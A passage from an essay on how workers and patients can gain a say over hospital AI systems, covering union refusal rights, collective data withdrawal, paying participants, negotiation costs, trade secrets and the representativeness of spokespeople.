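The interviewees fall into three types: reluctant suppliers of data, activists without enough support, and well-meaning practitioners who try to obtain consent for others but cannot do so for millions of people. The interviews cannot show how common each type is, because they covered only twelve volunteers, recruited partly through advocacy lists and researchers' chat groups. These volunteers probably know more about AI than most people whose posts end up in training data.

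The ladder fits individuals better than groups. Most of the nurses who gained some protection when the camera pilot stopped may never have been informed about it or consented to it. A representative can read the documentation on behalf of thousands of colleagues, but she can also accept a system that some of them would have refused.

### Refusal and payment

*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Tech Policy Press) reports that most American unions ask to be involved in deploying AI and do not reject it, but that National Nurses United is more hostile. Nurses at an earlier protest in California demanded that workers and unions decide "whether and how" employers deploy AI, according to *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (Association of Health Care Journalists). The power to decide "whether" is important because people who can't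 refuse a system have little to bargain with when they want to change it. Delgado and colleagues found no project that let participants rule out AI.

Individual refusal is weaker and can backfire. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patient records for training its discharge model, 400 of them from a community with good reason to distrust the hospital. If half of that community withdraw their records, the model loses only 2 per cent of its data and the hospital hardly notices. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so estimates about that community become about 41 per cent more uncertain, and the people who stay in may get worse predictions. If the community could withdraw all 400 records together, it could demand better tests for its members in return for staying.

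Unpaid meetings favour people who can afford to come. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* paid its interviewees $25 each for about an hour. At that rate, a hospital could hold four three-hour meetings a year with 12 patients for $3,600, a tiny fraction of the price of a system like Allegheny County's. Payment by the task, however, can discourage people from reading consent forms. An activist who used to label data online said that most workers skip long ones because "time is money". Paying them for the reading time would help.

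Pay can also make people less willing to object if they depend on the fee and expect the hospital to invite only agreeable patients next year. A patients' organisation could choose the members and pay them from a fund that the hospital cannot cut during a dispute. Patients would still have to negotiate separately for a vote on the threshold.

### Costs, secrets and spokespeople

Giving people formal power to decide takes more time than running a workshop. Kaiser's group of 34 negotiators spent more than 150 hours on AI. That is about 5,100 person-hours, or about five minutes for each employee the Alliance represents. A small hospital would have to spread that time over far fewer employees, which is a good reason for unions or groups of hospitals to negotiate shared terms.

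Managers at Kaiser worried most about delay. They said that AI develops quickly and that union representatives were too busy to assess every purchase. The unions replied that early involvement saves time, and described tools that Kaiser had bought before staff saw them. Neither side offered a comparison of similar projects, and whether early involvement saves time probably depends on the tool. Consulting nurses about software that sorts invoices, for example, would mostly waste their time.

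Trade secrets are a weaker reason to exclude people. German works council members and their experts are legally required to keep business secrets, so a company can show them confidential documents. But secrecy makes council members less useful as representatives, because they may be unable to tell colleagues why they accepted a system. A hospital, for example, could reduce this problem by keeping the supplier's code confidential but publishing error rates and thresholds.

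The spokespeople also may not represent everyone affected. Five union members on Kaiser's task force speak for about 62,000 people, from nurses to service staff, but not for the California nurses who protested. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes, but many Māori outside those tribes speak the language. Elections and limited terms help, but volunteers for a committee on AI will still tend to have strong views about it.

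The hardest conflict is between workers and the people they serve. In the call centres, nurses who wanted more time per call were probably also defending their patients. With the warning tool described earlier, a union could reasonably reject the lower threshold over the extra work, and a patient who wanted it could reasonably complain that nobody had asked her. Kaiser's agreement reserves no seats on the task force for patients. During the talks, staff and managers described what patients feared, including distrust in Black communities about the use of their data, so patients again took part only through proxies. Germany's conciliation boards, which can settle a deadlock between a hospital and its staff, have no seats for patients either.
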